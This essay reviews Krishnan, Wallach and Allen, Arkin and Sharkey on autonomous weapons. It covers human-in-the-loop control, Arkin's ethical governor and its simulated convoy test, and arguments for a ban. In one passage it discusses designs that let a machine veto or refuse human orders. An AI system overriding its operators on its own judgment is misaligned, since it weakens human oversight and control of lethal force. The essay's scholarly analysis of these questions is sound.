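Krishnan's distinction between defence and attack works for most cases, but the exceptions are serious. The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries were on the defensive when they shot down the wrong aircraft. Krishnan also wrote in 2013 that offensive roles were still beyond the available technology, but the Harpy already searched a wide area for radars and attacked them, which is close to his own description of an offensive weapon. It can do this because a radar emits a signal that identifies it and a person doesn't. A distinction between easy and hard targets might therefore describe the technology better.

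Krishnan seems to have had little sympathy for the view that automated killing is wrong in itself. Homan, apparently following him, pointed out that armed forces have used sea mines since the nineteenth century. The result for the victim is the same whether a mine or an autonomous robot kills them, and in both cases people are involved only indirectly, by placing the weapon and switching it on. Anyone who judges actions by their consequences should therefore treat the two alike.

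The comparison can also support the other side. By then, most of the world's governments had banned anti-personnel mines, partly because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. New Scientist reported in 2008 that anti-landmine campaigners were already turning their attention to robots. Homan accepted the comparison but still called the idea of automated killing perverse.

### What Krishnan feared, and what he wanted to ban

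The last chapter of *Killer Robots* is about arms control and what might happen without it. Krishnan imagined wars fought with tiny "nano" weapons and swarms of killing machines that could attack their makers. He warned that political leaders might not grasp what these weapons could do, just as he thought leaders in the 1950s had failed to grasp what nuclear weapons could do. He also thought that limited use of the new weapons could make war less deadly and, in some circumstances, might even bring world peace. The *Killer Robots* review treats this uncertainty as the core of the book.

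By 2013 he feared, more specifically, what governments would do with machines that obey. On E-IR he argued that an autonomous weapon could comply with the ethics of war, but that a government facing defeat might remove the safeguards. A criminal government could even use robots against its own people, since they would not hesitate to carry out a genocide as human soldiers normally would.

This reason for keeping a person in the loop differs from the ones that officers like Fetterman gave. The person matters as someone who might refuse, even if human judgement is no better than a machine's. Krishnan probably overstated how often people refuse. He wrote that only a very small number of psychopaths and sociopaths can become highly effective killers, but many ordinary people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Still, recruiting and commanding thousands of killers takes more organising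 than buying machines.

Krishnan had broad fears but proposed limited restrictions. In the 2009 article he wrote that an outright ban was unlikely to succeed and might not be desirable. He preferred a ban on particular types of offensive weapon, with special provisions for defensive ones. In 2013 he still wanted international limits on offensive roles, and also on uses outside war, such as domestic policing and counterterrorism.

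A partial ban has a better chance than a total one, because no navy would give up Phalanx. But inspectors would have to determine what a weapon's software allowed it to attack, and Adams had pointed out that little programming separates a machine that recommends an attack from one that carries it out. A government could comply until war started and then change the program, the kind of bad faith Krishnan feared most.

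The Australian Defence Force Journal recommended the book to policymakers, and a lecturer at the US Air War College praised it. It also reached human rights scholars through Marten Zwanenburg's review, *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (2010), in a University of Denver journal.

### "Moral Machines" and the loop

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University, asked whether people can build machines that make moral decisions. They called such machines artificial moral agents. The book covers machines in general, a wider subject than Krishnan's.

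The human's role still matters to their question. If a person approves every shot, that person makes the moral decision. The weapon would need ethics, or some substitute, only when it acts without approval. So people have reason to worry about the morals of armed robots mainly if they doubt the official promise to keep humans in the loop.

On 1 February 2009, Wallach and Allen posted extracts from Singer's book on their blog, Moral Machines. They wrote in *Robots at War* (2009) that Singer reinforced two concerns they already had, that talk of "keeping humans in the loop" did not reflect the growing autonomy of armed robots and that robot armies would make wars more likely.

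For the first concern they quoted Singer quoting Adams, who described the person in the loop as "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity" in case the system malfunctions. This describes a human on the loop, which in 2009 was a fair description of a sailor watching Phalanx but a poor one of a Predator crew. They also quoted Singer's passage on the 2005 Joint Forces Command report, which was only a forecast. The post shows that two specialists in machine ethics found Singer convincing, but it contains no new evidence. Adams's forecast had now reached a third set of readers through Singer, and a claim repeated in three places can be mistaken for three separate findings.

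Adams forecast the loss of human control but did not welcome it, and Homan quoted with approval Adams's reason for resisting it. In his article, Adams wrote that wars arise from human needs and serve human purposes, so they become pointless without close human participation "at some level."

The second concern, that wars would become more frequent, came from Lawrence Korb, a veteran of the Washington defence establishment whom Singer had interviewed. Korb supported unmanned systems because they save lives, but he feared that they would disconnect the armed forces from society, since people support a war more readily when it seems to require no sacrifice from them. In Krishnan's terms, this is a problem with the first step, because fighting by remote control has the same effect, and requiring a person to approve every shot would not prevent it.

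Wallach and Allen returned to the subject on 20 August 2010, when they posted the abstract of a review essay by Vik Kanwar, a law professor in India, on the books by Singer, Krishnan and Arkin and one by William Boothby on weapons law. Moral Machines' *Autonomy and Accountability in Robot Wars* (2010) describes Kanwar's concern about robots in war as "the gradual removal of humans", not the arrival of the machines. He was writing about international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight once a war has begun. It requires a commander to judge who is a combatant and how much harm to civilians is excessive. If he stays away from the battlefield but still makes those judgements, the law can work much as before. If he stops making them, it is hard to say whom the rules apply to.

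### Did either book point to a ban?

A month later Krishnan, Wallach and Allen reportedly all endorsed the Berlin Statement, which called for international limits on armed robots. Krishnan already wanted international law to restrict offensive weapons, although he had argued against prohibiting all of them.

Wallach and Allen started further from supporting a ban. Their blog posts in 2009 and 2010 expressed concern about armed robots but did not ask for a ban, and their book was about how machines might make moral decisions, which assumes that people will let machines make some. That assumption is compatible with a ban, since someone can want moral machines in hospitals and still want none that carry guns.

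## Ronald Arkin's "Governing Lethal Behavior": a machine might do better than the human

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed with Singer that targeting decisions were moving from people to machines, but he thought this could save civilians. The publisher's page for his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, quotes the hypothesis he gave the New York Times in 2008 that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can."

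The US Army paid for the research. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Arkin received a three-year grant of $300,000 to survey opinion, design a system, and then build and test a prototype. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, he said he wanted to make machines follow the existing rules of warfare and was not creating new ones.

### The case for the machine

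Arkin assumed that wars would continue and that soldiers would keep breaking the laws of war. Governments have written these laws, trained soldiers to follow them and punished some offenders, but atrocities persist. He blamed revenge after heavy losses, unclear orders, inexperience and frustration, among other causes. He thought that human biology was behind much of this and that training could not remove it, whereas a machine need not get angry or want revenge.

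The machine does not have to be perfect either. If it breaks the law less often than soldiers would in the same situation, fewer civilians die, and a government that could use it but sends soldiers instead accepts the extra deaths. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin concluded that there may then be a moral imperative to use such machines. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities.

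This argument is hard to reject for anyone who judges weapons by what they do to civilians. They can doubt that the machine will ever exist, or fear, as Korb did, that it would make wars more frequent. Otherwise, they can reject the conclusion only by holding that a machine should not decide to kill even when that would save lives.

Arkin also thought that the change was coming anyway. In his 2009 article *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he wrote that remote operators increasingly had too little time to make informed decisions, so robots would probably get more authority to decide for themselves. He quoted Adams's forecast that people would be unable to keep up, but listed it as a reason for optimism because machines could keep up.

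### At what level is the human in the loop?

Officials gave assurances that a human will always be in the loop, and Arkin's book asks at what level. A person might confirm every shot, or a commander might order a robot to take a position with whatever force it needs and leave the rest to the robot. In both cases a human makes a decision that leads to the killing, and by some usage both count as "in the loop".

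Some weapons already worked in the second way. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, for example, could fire a torpedo at a submarine by itself. A person is in charge of such a weapon and responsible for it but does not supervise each attack.

Arkin himself used "in the loop" in the broad sense in a paper published by UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office. He defined lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a target without a human starting or confirming the attack. He then wrote that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop", because a commander has to define the mission for a robot just as for a soldier.

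A killing usually follows from several decisions. Someone starts the operation, someone sends a weapon to an area, someone decides which kinds of target it may attack, and then a person or a machine decides to fire at this one. An army can give the last decision to a machine and still say truthfully that humans are in the loop, because they make all the others. On that reading, even the Harpy and the landmine have a human in the loop, so the phrase is not much of an assurance.

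The stricter definition, in which a person approves each use of force, is more useful because it specifies which decision a person must make. Under this definition, a robot ordered to take a position has no human in the loop, though it may have one on the loop if somebody is watching and can stop it. The definition is still somewhat ambiguous, since "each use of force" could mean a single missile or an attack on a whole convoy.

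Arkin's comparison with soldiers is a good defence of the broad usage, because officers don't approve every rifle shot. But a soldier ordered to take a position decides for himself when to shoot and can be held responsible for it. Arkin accepted that robots have no moral agency and that a human must always bear the responsibility for using them. When a robot replaces the soldier, the commander's role looks the same, but no person makes the decision the soldier used to make.

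An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, later suggested dropping the phrase because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. In the law article *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the idea worked for simpler systems but is no longer useful.

The people Arkin surveyed did see a difference between the two kinds of control. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, Arkin (2009) summarised an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Respondents found a robot under a soldier's direct authority less acceptable than a soldier, and the drop from that robot to an autonomous one was larger. Fifty-six per cent found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The sample wasn't representative, but the typical respondent, a Western man in his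 twenties or thirties who liked robots, was probably more favourable than most people.

### Six reasons and an Army survey

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article from 2010, gave six reasons why robots might eventually behave better than soldiers:

- They can hold their fire when they are unsure of a target, because they do not need to protect themselves.
- Engineers will develop sensors that observe a battlefield better than people can, such as radar that penetrates walls.
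- Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgement, such as fear and anger.
- They need not ignore information that contradicts what they already believe.
- They can combine information from more sources, and do it faster, before they fire.
- In a mixed team they could monitor everyone's behaviour and report violations, which might deter some.

The first reason, which Singer had also noticed, is the strongest because it needs the least new technology. But a tele-operated robot offers most of this benefit, since its operator is not in danger either. Arkin thought remote control had its own problem, which he called "numbed killing", because operators in Nevada were so far from the people they killed. The sixth reason does not require an armed robot, since an unarmed one with a camera could also report violations.

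For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relied on a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in November 2006. It covered soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Some of the other answers were:

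| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotions. But the 10 per cent figure covers blows and damaged property, so it is weak evidence of how often soldiers kill civilians unlawfully. A robot that never hit anyone could still kill more people by mistake. More than a quarter of the soldiers, and a third of the marines, did not agree that their superiors had made it clear that they must not mistreat non-combatants. If robots replaced the soldiers, the same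 superiors would give the robots their missions.

Some of Arkin's other evidence is weaker. He quoted a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. That category combines witnesses with murderers. He also cited the claim that only 15 per cent of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, a figure that historians have since disputed. If it is right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and this may protect civilians too. A robot would not have this reluctance, a concern close to Krishnan's.

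### Iran Air 655 as a human failure

Singer blamed the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on a crew that trusted its computer too much. Arkin put part of the blame on "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort or neglect information that doesn't fit what they already believe. He took this explanation from a 1991 study by the political scientist Scott Sagan and argued that robots need not have the problem.

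The Navy's findings fit Arkin's reading better than Singer's, because a machine acting on the ship's own data would have got the airliner's altitude right.

A robot on the Vincennes might still have fired. Software that matched the stray radio code to the airliner would also have identified it as an F-14. If Admiral Crowe was right that the false altitude report made no difference, software following the same rules of self-defence might have reached the same result. The robot also could not have held fire at risk only to itself, because hundreds of sailors were on board. Software can misidentify aircraft without stress, as the Patriot software did in 2003 when it mistook two allied aircraft for missiles.

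### How the governor checks a shot

Arkin's main technical idea was an "ethical governor", a piece of software that sits between the program that controls the robot and the parts that move it and fire its weapons. He took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a paper from 2012, describe the checks. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

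1. It turns the data from the sensors and the mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need and that someone has accepted responsibility. It also checks that the robot is certain enough about what the target is. If not, the robot can move to get a better view.
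3. It goes through the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. A single violation blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack, which has to come from the rules of engagement. If there is none, the robot does not fire, even if an attack would be legal.
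5. It searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire.

Arkin and colleagues also state this mathematically. Let P be the set of the robot's possible responses, and P(l-unethical) the subset that are lethal and unethical. The robot may not carry out any response ρ in P(l-unethical). If the control program proposes one, the governor replaces it with the null response ∅, which means not firing, or with an acceptable alternative. It also notifies the operator of the possible violation.

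The design favours holding fire, because a single prohibition stops an attack, while starting one takes more than permission. It also gives the machine a veto over the attack, whereas Singer had worried that people kept only a veto over the machine. Arkin wanted robots to have the right to refuse an unethical order, and 59 per cent of the people he surveyed agreed.

People still write the rules and can change them. In the prototype, an operator could override a constraint, and changing the rules that encoded the laws of war required two people's permission. Requiring two people is a reasonable protection against one reckless officer, but not against the kind of government Krishnan feared, which could choose both of them.

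### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In 2009 Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and could attack only inside two kill zones. The team set the drone's control program to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which the laws of war protect, and blocked the attack.

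In the second, it found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the mission orders required it. The convoy's importance was 2 on a scale of 5, and at that level the governor allowed only low collateral damage. It selected the 500-pound bomb and rejected a release position from which the blast would have damaged the hospital. It then found a position that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although the bomb might still kill anyone in the taxi.

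The result depended on two choices the team had made. One was a table that set how much collateral damage each level of importance could justify. The governor allowed none at level 1 and a high amount at level 5. This judgement is the core of proportionality, and the law of war leaves it to the commander in each case. Here the programmers made it beforehand, with values they described as purely hypothetical.

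The other choice was to have the governor try the most effective weapon first and move to a weaker one only if the first would do too much harm. In the team's hypothetical figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire had only a 20 per cent chance, but its radius was 20 feet, so it might well have spared the taxi. The governor never evaluated the Hellfire because the bomb had already passed. This is hard to reconcile with the principle Arkin took from the philosopher Michael Walzer, that soldiers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and accept some sacrifice in doing so.

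The test showed that the governor could apply its rules correctly to facts it already had, but not that a robot could find out those facts. The simulated drone could already tell soldiers from mourners and had the hospital's location. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate target recognition in war was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They didn't compare the governor's decisions with those of human pilots, so the test provided no evidence that a machine would do better.

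Recognition errors matter a great deal when there are few fighters among many civilians. If software correctly labels 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters, it will label 95 fighters and 495 civilians as fighters, so about five in six of those labelled are civilians. The governor would block some attacks on these civilians, for example near a hospital, but it cannot correct the label. The governor's certainty threshold helps only if the software takes into account how rare fighters are.

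In a much later paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reused the convoy and taxi scenarios to illustrate a way of scoring how ready a weapon is to comply with the law. They planned to simulate many variations of each scenario, which would be a harder test than the original.

### What Arkin left unsolved

In 2010 Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and listed five "daunting problems":

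- turning the laws of war into a form that a machine can use in real time
- making sure that the robot's behaviour stays within strict ethical limits
- recognising targets better than people do, especially telling combatants from non-combatants
- letting the robot adjust its constraints and behaviour after a violation
- making it clear who is responsible for sending a lethal machine on a mission

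An earlier version of this list omitted target recognition. The security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* reprinted the conclusion of Arkin's 2007 report, which contains only the other four items. The omission was strange, since the governor's other checks are of little use if the robot is wrong about who it is attacking.

The first problem was also still open in 2017. Arkin noted in his UN paper that ethical rules are usually abstract and imprecise, and often conflict in specific situations. The simulation avoided much of this by using clear rules, such as the one against attacking near a cultural landmark.

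In *Ethical Robots in Warfare* Arkin also listed eleven objections that others had raised. They included the difficulty of assigning blame, the risk that wars would become easier to start, the spread of the technology to terrorists, and the possibility that the armed forces would use research on ethical robots to justify other aims. He answered only briefly, writing that some of the problems were not unique to robots and that others would matter less because he wanted robots for very narrow tactical situations, not as one-for-one replacements for soldiers.

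A more serious objection is that Arkin compared real soldiers with imagined robots. His evidence on soldiers came from surveys and histories, while his claims about robots were about what engineers might eventually build. In 2009 a fair comparison of existing machines with existing soldiers would have had to include the Patriot, whose record was poor. A fair comparison of future robots with future soldiers would give the soldiers better technology too. The governor could check shots proposed by a human pilot, so that a missile would be fired only if the pilot chose to fire and the software allowed it. This would keep many of the benefits Arkin wanted without removing the human, except where there is no time for a person to decide. Noel Sharkey, who argued with Arkin directly, persistently criticized the claim that robots could become ethical.

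Arkin told doubters that saying nobody can build such a system doesn't make it true, or we wouldn't have submarines and supersonic aircraft. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but not evidence that the research will succeed.

By 2013 Arkin was saying that ethical robots were meant for wars between states, not for counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. This makes sense given the recognition problem. But the Army survey covered troops fighting an insurgency in Iraq, so his best evidence of human failure comes from a kind of war where he did not want the robots used in the near future.

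### A moratorium, but not a ban

In the 2013 essay, Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous weapons until they met international standards. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed a moratorium that April. Arkin thought a ban was premature because no one yet knew whether the technology could protect civilians. He also thought it was probably unenforceable, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. But he wrote that he was not opposed to removing the weapons from the battlefield if international society decided to.

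Arkin supported a moratorium on the weapons but found it hard to imagine one unless someone showed that they clearly violated the law. He thought existing law already prohibited using them until they could distinguish civilians from combatants and keep harm proportionate. If so, a moratorium would mostly enforce what the law already required. In 2015 he emphasized regulation more, and wanted to keep the weapons out of counterinsurgencies and use them alongside soldiers (Arkin 2015).

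In 2017 Arkin still thought the kind of technology he had proposed was probably "a decade or two away" from the battlefield. Armed forces already had Phalanx and the Harpy, which attacked targets without an ethical governor.

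## Noel Sharkey's case against letting machines choose targets, 2007–2012

Arkin admitted that software could not yet recognise targets reliably in most war situations. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, agreed with him on that point but disagreed with him about most other things. Arkin wanted engineers to keep working on the problem, while Sharkey wanted governments to ban machines from choosing human targets. Between 2007 and 2012, Sharkey became the best-known scientist to argue for such a ban.

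Sharkey was used to talking to the public. Sheffield had also made him a professor of public engagement, he held a media fellowship from a British research council from 2004 to 2009, and he had been a judge on the BBC's *Robot Wars*. His 2007 article was a three-page piece for computing professionals. In 2008 he wrote for AI researchers, for defence analysts and, in *Science*, for scientists in general. In 2009 he helped to found ICRAC.

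Sharkey's arguments changed little over these years, but his demands grew. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he called on governments to restrict or ban the deployment of autonomous weapons until they had discussed how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test". In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), published in the International Review of the Red Cross, he called for a total global ban on developing them.

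### From "in the loop" to full autonomy

Sharkey's central claim was that the American armed forces intended to automate killing. In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he wrote that most of their roadmaps since 2004 had included plans to do so. He called this a "staged move", in which people would at first approve each attack, later only supervise the machines, and finally have no role.

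Sharkey (2011) described the stages more fully in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, an article in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group. He expected machines to take over flying first, including take-off, navigation and avoiding obstacles, and then the selection of targets. Officials kept promising that a person would stay somewhere in the loop, but he thought that person's role would become "vanishingly small". The person would send in a swarm of robots and might be able to call it off, if the radio or satellite link still worked.

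The Air Force promised that people could override a system instantly during a mission, but they can do so only over a working link. If the link fails, a human on the loop can no longer intervene.

Sharkey did not expect the machines that chose targets to be intelligent. His lecture slides from January 2013, *ethical and IHL issues in military robotics* (Sharkey, 2013), illustrated autonomous targeting with a rule that a beginner could program: if a vehicle is inside a region set by GPS and gives off heat, select it and fire. He feared that armed forces would let a program this simple decide what to attack.

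### What the plans promised

The description fits the Air Force's plan of May 2009 best. Sharkey often quoted its prediction that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and that systems would make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. He dropped "increasingly" from the start of the passage, which made a gradual change sound complete. He also stopped quoting just before the paragraph that made lethal authority conditional on leaders settling the legal and ethical questions.

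The US Air Force asked whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to set. It wanted leaders to discuss these questions soon, so that the answers would guide the technology. Sharkey was asking largely the same questions, but his quotations from the plan did not show that the Air Force was asking them too.

Sharkey was right about the direction, though. The same pages describe a "potential path to this full autonomy", along which trust in the machines was to grow step by step. His account of a staged move fairly describes the technology the Air Force hoped to have, but the Air Force had not decided to let that technology kill without approval.

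His evidence for "since 2004" is weaker. In the 2011 article he claimed that all the American plans since 2004 had pushed for autonomous battlefield robots, but the only American plan he cited was the Air Force's from 2009. Elsewhere he quoted a 2005 report in which a National Research Council committee urged the Navy and Marine Corps to "aggressively exploit" autonomous vehicles, though the passage is about gaining experience with existing vehicles and does not mention choosing targets. He also pointed to the Crusher, a seven-ton Pentagon test vehicle that could drive itself, and to a trial in which several BAE Systems drones completed tasks together, but neither example shows who would decide to fire.

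The Pentagon's own roadmaps were more cautious than the Air Force's plan. The US Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* proposed a "feasible vision", with the warning that it did not imply a decision to build the systems or funding for them. It also set out a five-year budget of $18.9 billion for unmanned vehicles. Sharkey wrote of "massive spending" alongside the plans to take humans out of the loop. The sum is certainly massive, but more than four-fifths of it was for aircraft, and the budget table does not show how much, if any, would go to autonomous targeting.

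The next edition, the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, contained a firmer assurance. Officials acknowledged that unmanned systems still involved "a high degree of human interaction" and promised that for the foreseeable future people would keep control over the use of force and over which individual targets to attack. Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman quoted this promise in their May 2013 article *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, but gave it little weight because the same reports kept stressing the benefits of autonomy.

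The promise deserves more credit because it specifies which decision people would keep, unlike "a human will always be in the loop". Arkin's commander, who merely defines the mission, would not satisfy it. But the promise holds only "for the foreseeable future". A department that planned to keep the decision for now and give it up later could honestly make the same promise, so it does not refute Sharkey's claim about a staged move.

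Sharkey exaggerated how far humans had already left the loop. In *Killing Made Easy*, a 2012 book chapter, he wrote that a drone operator's only role was sometimes to decide, very quickly, whether to veto an attack. He gave no example, and in the same chapter he classed all armed drones as "man in the loop".

### A civilian, a rifle and an ice cream

Sharkey's first objection to the weapons was that they could not obey the rule of distinction, because robots lacked three things they would need.

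Sharkey argued that machines lacked the senses needed to choose targets. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers might show that something was a human being, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but he doubted they would work on moving people in a battle, since British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

Robots also lacked a definition of a civilian. A computer can follow any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, but the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" is useless unless the program also defines a civilian. Sharkey wrote that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. A 1977 protocol to the conventions defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Sharkey quoted this rule without considering that it would give a machine a usable default.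 But in a war against insurgents, a robot that followed the rule strictly would hardly ever fire, so its owners would be tempted to relax it.

Finally, Sharkey argued that robots lacked common sense and could not understand people's intentions. He gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

Sharkey's most famous example came in a reply to John Canning, a US Navy engineer who had proposed that machines target only other machines and leave people to target people. Sharkey answered that a robot could seldom hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and might not be able to tell what was a weapon. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who had pointed her ice cream at it to offer it some. An enemy could also trick the robot by putting weapons on the roof of a school or hospital.

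Sharkey's example of the child with the empty rifle is stronger than his example of the girl with the ice cream. The robot kills the girl because it mistakes her ice cream for a weapon, and better recognition would save her. But a robot that recognised the rifle perfectly would still shoot the child carrying it, unless it could also work out why he had it.

Sharkey accepted that in a war between armies in clearly marked uniforms, the problems might not be very different from those of ordinary bombing. In 2009 he predicted that for the next 25 years robots would at best be like the BLU-108, a bomb that releases four small warheads with sensors for heat and shape. The warheads can find a hot vehicle but cannot tell an army truck from a bus, so people have to drop them in the right place.

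He wrote that the big difference was range. The BLU-108 covers about 820 feet in every direction, whereas a mobile robot can go as far as its fuel or battery lasts. The objection is therefore partly about how far the robot can travel and how long it can operate. If a commander has checked a small area and the robot cannot leave it or stay long, the commander's judgement makes up for much of what the robot's sensors cannot do. Sharkey foresaw that governments might defend the weapons in this way, by confining them to a "kill box" and treating the operation as a bombing raid, but he still wanted new laws to restrict them.

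### The easy and the hard problem of proportionality

Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm once someone has decided to attack. The American armed forces already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". In his example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the software might reduce the number of children killed from 200 to 50.

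Deciding whether to attack at all is the hard problem, because someone has to weigh the expected civilian deaths against a military advantage that is hard to know. A strike may kill a commander but also turn the local population against the side that fired. Sharkey wrote that nobody has a way to measure the value of killing an insurgent against the lives of nearby children, so a programmer has no such measure to put into the machine.

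Human commanders have no measure of proportionality either, as Sharkey admitted. They make the decision almost daily, and he called the result subjective. They also make it on bad information. In 2002, CIA operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile, killing three people who were reportedly local men collecting scrap metal. Sharkey's stronger claim was that a decision with no correct formula should belong to someone who can defend it afterwards. That claim does not depend on people judging proportionality correctly.

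The hard problem is also less of an obstacle to a weapon like the Harpy than to a robot patrolling a town, because a commander can decide before launch that destroying a radar in an empty desert is worth the risk to civilians. But he must know roughly what the weapon will find, which is why Sharkey objected that the Harpy cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

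### Who answers for a mistake

Sharkey's remaining legal argument was that no one could properly be held responsible. He argued that a robot could not be, because punishing it would be as pointless as threatening to break the door off his washing machine if it failed to remove a stain. The fault might lie with the manufacturer, the programmer, the officials who bought the robot, the commander who sent it or an enemy who had tampered with it.

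Sharkey drew on "Killer Robots," a 2007 article in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity. By Sharkey's account, Sparrow answered that the machine could not be, and so using such weapons was not legitimate.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman disputed this in 2012. They wrote that trials after the event are only one of several ways to make armed forces obey the law, and that lawyers who insisted on individual criminal liability might block machines that would have reduced harm to civilians. Sharkey answered that without accountability more civilians could die, because nothing would enforce compliance.

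Neither side had evidence about which effect would be larger. Sharkey claimed that responsibility would be impossible to assign, but he showed only that it would be hard. A government could make the commander who sends the robot answer for whatever it does. Sharkey thought this unfair when the programmer was at fault. It might be, but it would also give commanders a strong reason not to send robots they did not understand.

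### Myths about AI and the word "evitable"

Sharkey took the word "evitable", meaning avoidable, from Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict". His title contradicted people such as Singer, who had called armed autonomous robots inevitable. Sharkey thought a major obstacle to a ban was the false belief that engineers would soon make the weapons humane, since lawmakers who believe this have little reason to act.

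Sharkey blamed what he called the myth of AI, which people had absorbed from science fiction, journalists and some roboticists. Anyone can come to believe it, because people readily see minds in things that move. American soldiers took their bomb-disposal robots fishing. In the mid-1990s a US colonel halted a test of a mine-clearing robot, which was losing a leg with each mine, because he felt the test was inhumane. When Gordon Johnson told the New York Times that robots did not get hungry or feel afraid, Sharkey pointed out that the same is true of a landmine.

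Sharkey borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, an AI professor at Yale. McDermott had used it to criticise programmers for naming a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" when they only hoped it would understand. He suggested calling the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

Arkin's work on robot guilt was Sharkey's main example. Arkin's rule was:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

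V_guilt rises each time a person tells the machine that it has broken a rule. When it exceeds a fixed limit, Max_guilt, the set of lethal actions the robot may take (P_l-ethical) becomes empty (∅), and the weapon stops firing. Sharkey said that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. He compared the mechanism to a thermostat that keeps a care home warm, which is not itself ethical because the ethical decision belongs to the people who made the owner install it.

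Sharkey was right to object to the words "guilt" and "humane", but Arkin's main argument does not need them. Arkin could say only that the software would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sharkey came close to conceding this when he wrote that the real value of the work would be in adding safety constraints to cut civilian deaths.

### His answer to the ethical governor

Sharkey objected that the governor checked proposed attacks against rules but relied for every fact on other systems that no one had yet built. It had no sensors of its own and could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. It also had no method for interpreting the law in a new situation or resolving conflicts between laws.

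Sharkey took an example from The Economist's report on Arkin's work, in which a drone hunting a car full of terrorists waits until the car has overtaken a school bus. He asked how the drone would know that the bus carried children and not guards. He preferred to spend the money on better ethical training and monitoring for soldiers. That might help, but Arkin's case started from the fact that training had failed to prevent atrocities, and Sharkey offered no evidence that more training would succeed.

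Sharkey claimed that Arkin did no research on either distinction or proportionality. This is fair for distinction but goes too far for proportionality. The governor had a proportionality rule, though Arkin's team had filled its table of acceptable harm with hypothetical numbers.

### Could governments prevent it?

Sharkey's model was the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which coalitions of campaign groups had brought about. He counted 133 countries that had signed the landmine treaty and 107 that had adopted the one on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China had stayed out, but he saw little substantial use of the weapons since. But Syrian and Russian forces later used cluster munitions on a large scale, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

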